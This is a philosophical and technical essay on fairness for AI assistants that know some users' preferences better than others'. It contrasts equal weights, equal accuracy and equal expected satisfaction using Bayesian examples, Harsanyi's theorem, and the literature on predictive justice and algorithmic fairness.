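# Equal treatment by an AI that knows some people's interests better than others'

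## Three meanings of equal treatment when knowledge is unequal

Equal treatment can mean three things when an AI system knows some of the people it serves better than others. Suppose an assistant has worked with one person for years and started with another this morning. Even if its objective gives both people the same importance, its choices will fit the long-standing user better. Whether the newcomer has a complaint depends on what ought to be equal: the importance each person has in the objective, the accuracy of the AI's estimates of each person's interests, or how well the AI can be expected to serve each of them.

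### An AI that has to find out what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of building such machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, and even artifacts and social structures as behaviour.

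The formal version is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced under the name in its title. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ (theta), that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, called its prior, and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this framework, with a robot that updates its belief after each human action.

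Russell's talk slides, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give a small example of how much the evidence matters. A person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, and the robot initially treats every split of a dollar between the two as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Making two staples is worth the most at first, $1.02, but the robot then infers a preference for staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers near-indifference and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. A person with the same preferences therefore gains about four dollars by conveying them well.

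An AI that serves many people has to learn each person's preferences (theta). Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes Russell's reply to the charge that he wants to install one set of values in every machine. Russell says a machine could in principle learn billions of separate predictive models, one for each person on Earth, while treating all of them as uncertain and incomplete. A simple utilitarian AI would then maximise the sum of everyone's utility. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) formalises this objective for one robot and N people. The robot picks the course of action with the largest sum of rewards, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N. The paper mentions an egalitarian alternative, which maximises the smallest reward, but uses the sum.

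Russell lists how a machine should decide for several people among the open problems of his programme. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised Russell's book, also found that much work remains in moving from one person to many. Most of that discussion concerns people who want incompatible things. Unequal knowledge is a separate difficulty that arises even when nobody's preferences conflict.

### Why the knowledge will be uneven

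The most obvious cause is the amount of data. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) tested a method for adapting a language model to individual users, varying how much of each user's history it could use while keeping the users and test questions fixed. On a classification benchmark, the method's macro-F1 was 0.560 with one record per user and 0.621 with the full history. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare categories as heavily as common ones. Since the users were the same, the gap comes from the data, not from some users being harder to model. When *Aplaud* (2026) cut each user's training data to a tenth, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.3% on one dataset and from 79.4% to 69.1% on another. Both lower figures were worse than those of a model with no personalisation. A few records can evidently mislead a system that relies on them too heavily, and a prior helps guard against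 that.

Two people with equally long records can still differ in how clearly their behaviour shows what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, a person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time, but a person with β = 0.2 picks it only 55% of the time, so the second person's choice gives very little information about what they want.

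Even this model may understate the difficulty, since people's mistakes are often systematic. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that a chess player who blundered into a forced loss wanted to lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that adding random noise to a model of a rational chooser fixes the problem. If they are right, a longer record won't necessarily help someone whose mistakes follow a pattern that the AI's model leaves out.

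Language matters because much of the evidence about people is text. Developers train chatbots using reward models, which score responses according to how much people would prefer them. *mR3* (2025) compared several reward models and found that a family trained only on English data led on an English benchmark but underperformed on multilingual ones. *CroCo* (2026) describes a benchmark for this weakness, with the same kinds of prompts and responses in 23 languages other than English. These tests measure the general quality of responses, not what a particular speaker wants, so they are indirect evidence. Developers can narrow the gap, as the multilingual models in *mR3* show.

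An AI can also predict a person's preferences better when many other people share them, because it fills the gaps in one person's record with patterns from other people's records. *PAFO* (2026) reports that common preferences can dominate the training of a reward model, that users with rare preferences supply few training signals, and that even personalised models are substantially less accurate for those users. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models were poorly aligned with the opinions of several demographic groups and that prompting a model toward a group's views did not overcome the problem.

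Some researchers on algorithmic fairness have noticed that their methods assume that preferences are known. In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) start from the rule that similarly qualified people should receive similar outcomes, but allow exceptions that the people concerned prefer. For example, three equally qualified students who want interviews with different employers may each get their favourite. This works only if the scheduler knows which employer each student prefers. Kim and colleagues call this the most nontrivial of their technical assumptions, and warn of bias if a system estimates a minority's preferences "with lesser accuracy". A scheduler with a wrong belief about one student's preference would send that student to the wrong employer and still classify the result as fair.

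Mechanism design, the study of rules for dividing things among people with different preferences, defines fairness in terms of preferences that the decision-maker knows or can obtain. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* that when a system has to estimate those preferences, fairness also involves who bears the errors. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) raises a related worry. In that paper, a fair rule leaves nobody wishing to belong to another group, but if the system measures some groups more precisely than others, people could want to switch groups for that reason alone.

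### Ana and Ben

A person's interest, as the term is used here, is what is good for them or what they would want on reflection. Russell speaks of preferences, which can differ from interests because people sometimes prefer what they would reject after thinking about it. In the example that follows, a person's interest is a single number θ, and the AI serves the person well by choosing an action close to θ. This is a drastic simplification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, some of which have no common scale. But one number is enough to show that equal treatment can mean several different things, and a more realistic model of people is unlikely to remove the differences.

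The AI begins with a prior about each person, which it usually draws from the population. It combines this prior with evidence about the person to form a posterior, its revised set of probabilities. The posterior mean, or average of the posterior, is the AI's best estimate of the person's interest. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of that estimate that comes from evidence about the person rather than from the prior.

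In symbols, let θ follow a normal distribution across the population, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each answer that a person gives equals θ plus random noise, also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. After n answers with average ȳ:

- reliability: r = n / (n + 1)
- posterior mean: m = r × ȳ + (1 − r) × 0 = r × ȳ
- expected squared error of the estimate: v = 1 / (n + 1) = 1 − r

The formulas follow from counting pieces of information. The prior is as informative as one answer because its variance equals that of the noise in an answer. So the AI has n + 1 equally informative pieces, n of them from the person, and averaging them leaves a variance of 1/(n + 1).

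Suppose Ana has given nine answers and Ben has given one. Ana's reliability is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and the population average is 0. If Ana's answers average 1 and Ben's single answer is also 1, the AI estimates Ana's interest at 0.9 and Ben's at 0.5. Statisticians call this pull toward the population average "shrinkage". It is stronger where the evidence is weaker, and it does the most harm to people whose interests really are far from the average.

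Reliability rises quickly and then levels off, from 0.5 after one answer to 0.75 after three, 0.9 after nine and 0.95 after nineteen. Actual systems behave in a loosely similar way. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), performance improved rapidly with the first few items of a user's history and then levelled off, though it fluctuated somewhat, unlike the formula's smooth curve.

The same formula covers the other causes of unequal knowledge. If each answer has noise variance k instead of 1, reliability becomes n / (n + k). Someone whose answers have a noise variance of 9 would need nine of them to reach Ben's 0.5. So the AI could know Ben less well than Ana even if he had talked to it as much as she has.

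All of this assumes that people answer honestly, which is a strong assumption when one AI acts for several people. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that, if there are no limits on what people may want, almost any method of learning from several people's demonstrations gives someone a reason to misrepresent their preferences. The exceptions are methods that allow only two possible outcomes, methods that let one person choose from a fixed menu, and methods that pick at random among these. Honesty is easier to assume when the AI serves Ana and Ben separately, since neither gains by exaggerating.

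### Equal weights, unequal service

Suppose the AI makes one decision for Ana and another for Ben, and neither takes anything from the other person. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the action a and that person's interest θ. The AI doesn't know θ, so it works with the expected loss, which splits into two parts:

E[(a − θ)²] = (a − m)² + v

Only the first part depends on the action, and it is zero when a = m. So the AI does best by acting on the posterior mean, which leaves an expected loss of v, the expected squared error of the estimate. This loss is 0.1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. It would be 1 for a stranger for whom the AI has no answers.

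The AI did not favour Ana. A weight is the factor by which the AI multiplies a person's welfare in the sum it maximises, and both weights here are 1. If the AI multiplied Ben's loss by ten, the action that minimises it would still be Ben's posterior mean, and his expected loss would still be 0.5. When decisions are separate and have no side effects, no positive weight improves the service Ben gets.

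The result holds for an AI that has to act on what it already knows. Quanta Magazine reports an example of Russell's in which a robot, Robbie, considers booking an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the payoff to Harriet is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Robbie can only book or do nothing, it should act on the average and book. If Robbie can consult Harriet first, the expected payoff rises above +10, because Harriet will stop bookings that would be mistakes. Russell's general principle is that an AI may replace uncertainty about an objective with its average only when no further evidence is available.

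### The three standards

Ana and Ben have equal weights and unequal losses, so whether the AI treats them equally depends on the standard. Write Uᵢ for the welfare of person i and wᵢ for that person's weight. The AI chooses the action, or the set of actions, that maximises

w₁ E[U₁] + w₂ E[U₂] + … + w_N E[U_N]

where each expectation uses everything the AI knows.

Equal weights means that wᵢ = wⱼ for any two people i and j. This is a property of the objective, and a programmer could check it without knowing anything about the people.

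Equal accuracy means that the expected squared error of the AI's estimate, E[(mᵢ − θᵢ)²], is the same for everyone. It concerns only what the AI knows, so it applies even to an AI that never acts.

Equal expected satisfaction means that the AI's actions give everyone the same expected loss. A person's loss is how far the service they receive falls short of service that exactly matches their interest.

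Adding up people's utilities has a basis in economic theory. Russell's slides from the Future of Life Institute cite a result of the economist John Harsanyi: if people share the same beliefs about the future, then any policy that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The result doesn't determine the weights. According to Finocchiaro and colleagues, economists usually account for equity by adjusting the weights, but rarely explain how to choose them.

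Accuracy and satisfaction are different standards when people differ in how much an error hurts them. For Ana and Ben the two coincide, because the expected loss equals the expected error. Let sᵢ be the stakes for person i, so that the loss is sᵢ × (a − θᵢ)². A poor choice of music has low stakes for most listeners, while a poor choice of diet has high stakes for someone with kidney disease. The posterior mean is still the best action, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change which action minimizes it, but the expected loss is now the stakes times the expected error.

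| | Expected error, Ana / Ben | Stakes, Ana / Ben | Expected loss, Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.1 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Ben answers nine questions too, but has more to lose | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1 / 5 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Ben has one answer, and Ana has more to lose | 0.1 / 0.5 | 5 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The weights are equal in every row. In the middle row, the AI knows both people equally well, but Ben's expected loss is still five times Ana's. In the bottom row, their expected losses are equal, but the AI knows Ben much less well. So equal knowledge and equal expected loss don't imply each other.

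Finocchiaro and colleagues observe that definitions of fairness in machine learning mostly concern a model's outputs, and commonly assume that a favourable output is worth the same to everybody. Comparing two groups' error rates looks like comparing how well off the system leaves them only if we make that assumption. Otherwise, it compares only how accurate the system is for each group.

Stakes and weights are both numbers that multiply a loss. Ben's stakes measure how much a mismatch harms him, which the AI can get wrong, while his weight is somebody's choice about how much his welfare should count. Doubling either one has the same effect on the AI's decisions, so someone who saw only the decisions could not tell which had changed. But an AI that takes more trouble over the kidney patient's diet than over someone else's music can still give the two people equal weight.

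The extreme case is Robert Nozick's utility monster, which Russell discusses in BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*. The monster's joys and miseries are far greater than anyone else's, so a decision-maker who maximises total happiness gives it a grossly unequal share of resources. Its welfare has the same weight as everyone else's, and the unequal share results entirely from its larger stakes. Russell adds that people may pretend to be monsters to get more. Saying that Ben's stakes are five times Ana's also assumes a common unit for the two people's welfare, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* counts such comparisons among the unsettled issues.

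### Personal service, shared decisions and scarce goods

How the standards relate to one another depends on what the AI is deciding. The cases so far have all been personal service, a decision for one person that takes nothing from anyone else. In these cases the weights make no difference, and a person's expected loss is the stakes times the expected error. Real personal service is rarer than it looks. Rohin describes an example from *Human Compatible* in which Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, and her AI arranges for Ivan to be even later. Harriet may think of that as personal service, but it delays Ivan.

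A shared decision is one decision that applies to several people at once. Russell draws roughly this line in his exchange with Gardels: an action that affects only Chinese people can follow their preferences, an action that affects only Americans can follow theirs, and one that affects both groups will need trade-offs where they disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben share a thermostat, and the AI knows both of their interests perfectly. With equal weights and equal stakes, it picks the midpoint, and each of them loses a quarter of the squared distance between their interests. If Ana's stakes rise from 1 to 5, the setting moves to within a sixth of the distance from her ideal. Her loss is then about 0.14 of the squared distance, and Ben's is about 0.69. So Ana and Ben can be very unequally satisfied even when the AI weights them equally and knows both of their interests perfectly. The weights also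 matter in a shared decision, since a larger weight for Ben would move the setting toward his ideal. When the AI has to estimate the two interests, equal weights may not give Ana and Ben equal influence over the setting.

When a good is scarce, some people get it and others don't. In the BBC Science Focus article, Harriet comes home hungry and asks the robot Robbie for dinner, but it leaves for Somalia, where people need its help more urgently. If Robbie gives everyone's interests equal weight, it spends its scarce time where the expected benefit is greatest, and Harriet gets no dinner however well it understands her tastes. Expected satisfaction can be equal here only before the decision, for instance if the AI draws lots between people with equal needs. Accuracy also matters in a different way, because the AI's estimates of people's needs determine who gets the good at all.

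## The view that equal weights are enough

On the view that equal weights are enough, an AI treats people equally if its objective gives the same weight to a benefit of a given size, whoever receives it. Ana's expected loss of 0.1 and Ben's of 0.5 are compatible with equal treatment in this sense. Ben's loss is bad, and the AI has a reason to reduce it, but the loss does not show that the AI has treated him unequally.

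### Equal consideration of interests

The best-known philosophical statement of the view is in the third edition of Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* (2011). His principle of equal consideration of interests requires us to give similar interests the same weight, no matter whose they are. A person's race, for example, has no bearing on how bad their pain is. If an act would harm one person more than it would benefit another, we should not do it, even if we care more about the person who would benefit. Singer doubts that people share any morally important ability to the same degree, so he bases equality on how we count interests, not on facts about abilities.

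The principle guarantees neither equal treatment nor equal results, and Singer calls it a minimal principle of equality. In one of his cases, a rescuer with two shots of morphine finds two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain with a gashed thigh. A second shot for the person in agony would relieve more pain than a shot for the other person, so the person in agony should get both. This treatment is unequal, but it leaves the two in a more similar condition. In another case, one patient has lost a leg and may now lose a toe, the other may lose a leg, and there are supplies for only one of them. Singer would save the leg, even though this leaves the worse-off patient further behind.

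In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, the philosopher R. M. Hare takes much the same position on justice. He finds it hard to see how we could be just between competing interests except by giving equal weight to equal interests, and he accepts that this may not produce an equal distribution. He adds that utilitarians still have good reasons to favour fairly equal distributions, because extra money does less for someone who already has plenty and inequality breeds envy and hatred. Neither reason helps Ben much. A government can move money from one person to another, but the AI can't turn some of its understanding of Ana into an understanding of Ben.

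### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Singer and Hare give reasons for counting interests equally. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, tried to show why we should add them up at all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain his aggregation theorem with two people. It has three premises:

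- Ana and Ben each rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.
- The moral ranking of prospects, which here is the AI's ranking, also follows expected utility.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this premise Ex-Ante Pareto.

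We measure each person's utility on a scale from 0, for the worst service the AI could provide, to 1, for the best. Let M(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome in which Ana's utility is a and Ben's is b, with M(0, 0) = 0 and M(1, 1) = 1.

Now compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ana a and Ben b, and tails gives them both 0. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ana a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben b. Ana has an even chance of a or 0 in either toss, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0. By Ex-Ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good, so

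½ M(a, b) + ½ M(0, 0) = ½ M(a, 0) + ½ M(0, b)

and therefore M(a, b) = M(a, 0) + M(0, b).

The remaining step holds Ben at 0. Expected utility theory defines Ana's utility of a as the level that is exactly as good for her as a gamble with probability a of the best service and otherwise the worst. Ben gets 0 either way, so by Ex-Ante Pareto M(a, 0) = a × M(1, 0). The same reasoning gives M(0, b) = b × M(0, 1), and so

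M(a, b) = w_Ana × a + w_Ben × b

where w_Ana is M(1, 0) and w_Ben is M(0, 1). The moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the two utilities.

People who care about equal results will probably object to the coin tosses. If a and b are both 1, the "together" toss always leaves Ana and Ben equally well served, while the "apart" toss gives one of them the best service and the other the worst. Ex-Ante Pareto ranks the tosses as equal because each person faces the same risk in both. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, some critics accept the Pareto principle for known outcomes but reject it for uncertain prospects. These critics will sometimes have to prefer a prospect that is slightly worse for everyone, such as a "together" toss with a slightly smaller prize. Whether that is acceptable is one of the main disagreements between defenders of equal weights and defenders of equal expected satisfaction.

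*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem's weights are the same in every state and under every policy. So an AI that satisfies the premises can't raise Ben's weight when it knows little about him.

The theorem assumes that people share the same beliefs. When they don't, fixed weights are worse for them, judged by their own beliefs, than weights that shift over time. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares the shifts to settling bets, because the AI gives more priority to the people whose beliefs better predict what it later observes. The example of Ana and Ben avoids this complication because it uses only the AI's probabilities.

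### Why the weights should be equal

The theorem doesn't make the two weights equal. If we measured Ben's utility from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, we would have to divide his weight by 100 to keep the same ranking. Mononen reports in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that critics regard the weights as meaningless because the theorem gives no way to separate a person's weight from their utility.

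Equal weights need a further premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality: an outcome gets neither better nor worse if people trade levels of well-being with one another. For any two levels p and q, then, Ana at p and Ben at q is as good as Ana at q and Ben at p:

u_Ana(p) + u_Ben(q) = u_Ana(q) + u_Ben(p)

Rearranging gives u_Ben(q) − u_Ben(p) = u_Ana(q) − u_Ana(p). Any change in well-being therefore counts equally whether it happens to Ben or to Ana. But the premise makes sense only if we can compare Ana's well-being with Ben's.

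Equal weights do not determine how much a gain matters to someone already well off. Amartya Sen objected that utility in the theorem might not be proportional to well-being. If it is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2. Gains to the worse off then count for more, even though the weights are equal. Counting gains this way would not improve Ben's personal service, because the AI's uncertainty about him is symmetrical, so acting on its best estimate is still the best it can do under any loss that grows with the size of the mismatch.

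### The impartial observer

In his other main argument, Harsanyi imagines a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place. One prospect is morally better than another if she would prefer it. In Ana's place she would have Ana's tastes and rank prospects as Ana does, and likewise for Ben. Her expected utility is therefore half of Ana's utility plus half of Ben's, with both measured on her own scale. The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that this average follows without any additional ethical postulate. But Philippe Mongin finds that one way of making the observer's comparisons objective leads to a weighted sum in which the weights need not be equal.

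Suppose the observer has a common scale and knows that the AI has nine answers from Ana and one from Ben. She must choose the weights before learning which of them she will be. Her expected loss is

½ E[loss to Ana] + ½ E[loss to Ben]

This is half the sum that an AI with equal weights minimises, so whatever the evidence, the AI's best action is also best for her. In personal service, any positive weights give her an expected loss of 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. Unequal weights would not lower that loss, and they would raise her expected loss in decisions where Ana and Ben compete.

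The shared thermostat shows the drawback of relying on equal weights alone. Suppose the AI estimates Ana's interest at 0.9 and Ben's at 0.5, as it did when all their answers averaged 1.

| Weights, Ana / Ben | Setting | Expected loss, Ana / Ben | Observer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.7 | 0.14 / 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 1 / 3 | 0.6 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 3 / 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 / 0.59 | 0.35 |
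| 0 / 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 / 0.50 | 0.38 |

Tripling Ben's weight lowers his expected loss by 0.03 and raises Ana's by 0.05, which is a bad trade for an observer who is equally likely to be either of them. Ben is worse off than Ana, but extra weight does little to help him because 0.50 of his 0.54 expected loss under equal weights comes from the AI not knowing what he wants, and no weight can reduce that part.

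This argument for equal weights depends on the observer averaging over the two places. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, but he did not let the choosers use probabilities and had them judge each option by its worst position. An observer who followed his rule would choose the bottom row and set the thermostat entirely by the AI's estimate for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Rawls had poor reasons for excluding probabilities. But the argument still gives no reason to accept equal weights to anyone willing to give up some average welfare to improve the worst position.

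### The name-swapping test

We can check an AI for this kind of impartiality by swapping Ana's and Ben's names along with the evidence about them, so that Ben now has the nine answers and Ana has the one. An impartial AI will act the same way, except with the names swapped. An AI with equal weights passes because it now acts on 0.9 for Ben and 0.5 for Ana, and it leaves the thermostat at 0.7. An AI that gives Ana three times Ben's weight fails because it would move the thermostat from 0.8 to 0.6.

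The main objection is that the test takes the unequal evidence as given. Ben would get excellent service if he had Ana's record, but his complaint is that he doesn't have it. Weights determine how the AI responds to its beliefs about people, but don't make those beliefs equally sensitive to what is true of each person. Equal weights may therefore leave Ana's and Ben's true interests with unequal influence over a joint choice.

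Philosophers who defend equal weights mostly have in mind someone who knows the interests being weighed. Singer says that we can't tell where equal consideration will lead until we know what interests people have. Hare assigns the fullest kind of moral thinking to an imaginary archangel with superhuman knowledge of the facts, and he counts the desires people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused. An AI can give equal weight only to its estimates of those desires.

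These estimates are likely to be worst for the people the AI understands least. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, expects significant errors when we judge the utilities of people whose culture and social background differ greatly from ours, though he insists that such judgments are still meaningful. Errors about stakes are especially harmful. If the AI thinks Ben has half as much at stake as he really does, it will make every trade-off exactly as if it had halved his weight. It would still pass the name-swapping test, because it would make the same mistake about Ana if she had Ben's record.

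Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related problem with the data that developers use to train AI systems. If most of the people who rate a model's outputs don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, then counting every rating equally can produce a harmful system, and may be what philosophers call an epistemic injustice. A defender of equal weights can accept this criticism, because giving equal weight to people's interests may require giving more weight to the ratings of those who know more about the harm.

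### What the defender can say

The most direct reply is that an AI can be impartial even if it knows some people's interests less well than others'. A doctor with twenty years of notes on one patient and none on another will probably treat the familiar patient better, but this is no evidence that she cares less about the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote Harsanyi's remark that a rational and impartial person must act as if she could compare people's utilities, even when her information is too poor to do so objectively. The same applies to the AI. If it had reason to think it was underestimating how much Ben had at stake, it should already have raised its estimate, and any further adjustment in his favour would be a guess. This reply is less convincing when the errors come from a flaw in the AI's model, such as a systematic mistake about how people like Ben express themselves. Ben could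 then legitimately criticise the model, though not the equal weights.

Defenders can also point out that any other rule gives up expected welfare. Unequal weights do so in the thermostat case. With personal service, an AI that can't learn anything more about Ben can equalise the two losses only by serving Ana worse, which would add 0.4 to her expected loss without reducing his. This is a strong consideration, but it shows only that other kinds of equality reduce expected welfare. People who value equal results for their own sake already accept that they may have to give up some welfare to get them.

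Finally, an AI that weights Ana and Ben equally will ask Ben first if questioning either takes the same effort, because one more answer would cut his expected loss from 0.5 to 0.33 but Ana's only from 0.1 to 0.09. So a defender of equal weights need not treat the gap in knowledge as permanent.

But the view implies that Ben has no complaint merely because he gets worse service. He can complain if the AI gives his welfare less weight than Ana's, or if it fails to ask a question that was worth asking. If it does neither, it has treated the two of them equally, even if his expected loss is fifty times hers. That loss is still exactly as bad, on this view, as an equal loss to Ana.

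## The view that interests must be estimated with equal accuracy

On the view that accuracy must be equal, Ben has a complaint even before the AI does anything for him. The AI estimates his interests less accurately than Ana's, with an expected error of 0.5 for him and 0.1 for her, and this view counts that gap itself as treating him worse.

### Why being misunderstood might matter in itself

People mind being misjudged even when it has no consequences. The philosopher Brian Hedden recalls a well-known case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. In 1995 the African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers hold that a belief like hers is objectionable in itself, even if statistics about the club support it and no bad behaviour follows. An AI that has one answer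 from Ben does something similar, since half of its estimate of him comes from facts about other people.

*Epistemic injustice* means wronging people as knowers, for instance by giving their testimony too little credit. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Tech* (2022) argues that data science can harm people as knowers, and that this matters morally even when they are not harmed in other ways. It adds that not every such harm is unjust.

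Whether Ben suffers one depends on why the AI's estimate of him is poor. In the original example, the AI doesn't discount his word, because it gives his single answer the same weight it gave Ana's first answer. But if it wrongly assumed that people who talk like Ben give very noisy answers, with a noise variance of 9 instead of 1, his answer would make up only a tenth of the estimate, and the expected error would rise from 0.5 to 0.82. Ben could then fairly say that the AI doesn't take his word seriously. If the estimate is poor only because his record is short, it is harder to say what the AI has done to him.

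### Predictive justice

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone give the most developed version of the view in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023). They hold that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing its performance for systematically advantaged ones.

This is a priority rule, and it can conflict with strict equality. Suppose a model's expected error is 0.2 for both a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one, and training it differently would lower the disadvantaged group's error to 0.1 but raise the advantaged group's to 0.21. Strict equality rules out the change, but Lazar and Stone's principle requires it unless a rise of 0.01 counts as disproportionate. The principle also permits a large gap if the worse-served group's error can't be reduced without an unreasonable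 increase in the other's. It doesn't apply to Ana and Ben if they differ only in how long they have used the AI, because new users are not a systematically disadvantaged group.

Lazar and Stone restrict the principle in this way because of an empirical claim about how unjust societies produce knowledge. They argue that our tools for representing the world, from sensors to the census to medical research, treat advantaged people's experience as normal and work best for them, which helps sustain the injustice. If they are right, developers have a reason to put disadvantaged groups first, both to remedy past injustice and to avoid contributing to more.

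They keep this requirement separate from the justice of whatever people do with the predictions, partly to avoid circularity. We want predictions to help justify decisions, but judging a prediction by the decisions it leads to already assumes something about which decisions are right. They also worry that developers who judge models only by their effects will build them to serve political ends, bypassing the democratic process. They propose testing a model's performance over a range of reasonable decision thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it. They accept that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than the justice of predictions, but think that those who design and deploy the model have a special responsibility for its predictions.

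These reasons are strongest when one body makes the prediction and another decides, as when a judge consults a risk score. They are weaker for a personal assistant, which both estimates what Ben wants and acts on the estimate. The circularity worry also has less force, because the assistant makes the estimate to serve Ben. So it is harder to say why an error about Ben would matter apart from its effect on him, unless one accepts that misunderstanding him is a wrong in itself.

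Lazar and Stone argue that the seriousness of a predictive injustice depends on how much of the model's underperformance was avoidable. They consider a gap in performance worse if it has an objectionable cause than if it results from an innocent statistical fact. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Who is responsible for the model also matters, because a state or a large technology company does more harm by going along with an injustice than a small contractor does.

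The cause of evidence may matter even when the evidence is accurate. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes asking whether evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. In the paper's examples, a predictive policing algorithm fails this test and a camera-based system passes. If the test is sound, some ways of making a model more accurate about a disadvantaged group are objectionable, because they use evidence that is informative only because of past injustice. But the paper is about punishing people on such evidence, and the objection seems weaker when an AI uses the evidence to help them.

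### Hedden's coins

Hedden's argument is the main challenge to any demand for equal accuracy. It grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that the tool's predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Several theorems then showed that when groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs, no predictor can satisfy all the popular fairness criteria, except in marginal cases such as perfect prediction.

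Hedden concludes that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagines that each person is given a coin at random and then separately assigned at random to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict the flips more accurately, and the predictor ignores which room a person is in.

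| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 3 + 1 = 4 of 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 of 20 |
| Tails people wrongly predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads people wrongly predicted tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The predictor makes twice as many mistakes about room B as about room A. A difference in base rates can't explain this, because half the people in each room are heads people. By the measure used for Ana and Ben, the predictor's expected squared error is about 0.16 in room A and 0.24 in room B. The error is higher in room B because the chances there are closer to even. The predictor violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden checks, including equal overall error rates. It satisfies only calibration, which requires that, in both rooms,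 the share of people with a given score who turn out to be heads people equals that score.

One could object that these predictions are trivially fair because they have no consequences for anyone. Hedden answers that anyone who says this has already accepted his point that the predictor is fair. He adds that we could attach payoffs to the predictions without treating anybody differently because of their room. He grants that the case is unrealistic, that nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. But a single fair predictor with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness doesn't require equal rates.

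Lazar and Stone reply that the coin case contains no predictive injustice because an innocent statistical artefact fully explains the gap, there is no background injustice, and nothing is at stake. If people play the game repeatedly under the same conditions, with benefits and burdens attached, it starts to look more unfair, and adding systematic injustice makes it look even worse. They think that very abstract cases often remove the features that make real predictions unjust, and that people who rely on these cases then assume the features can be added back without changing the verdict. They also think a norm can be genuine even if it holds only in certain contexts.

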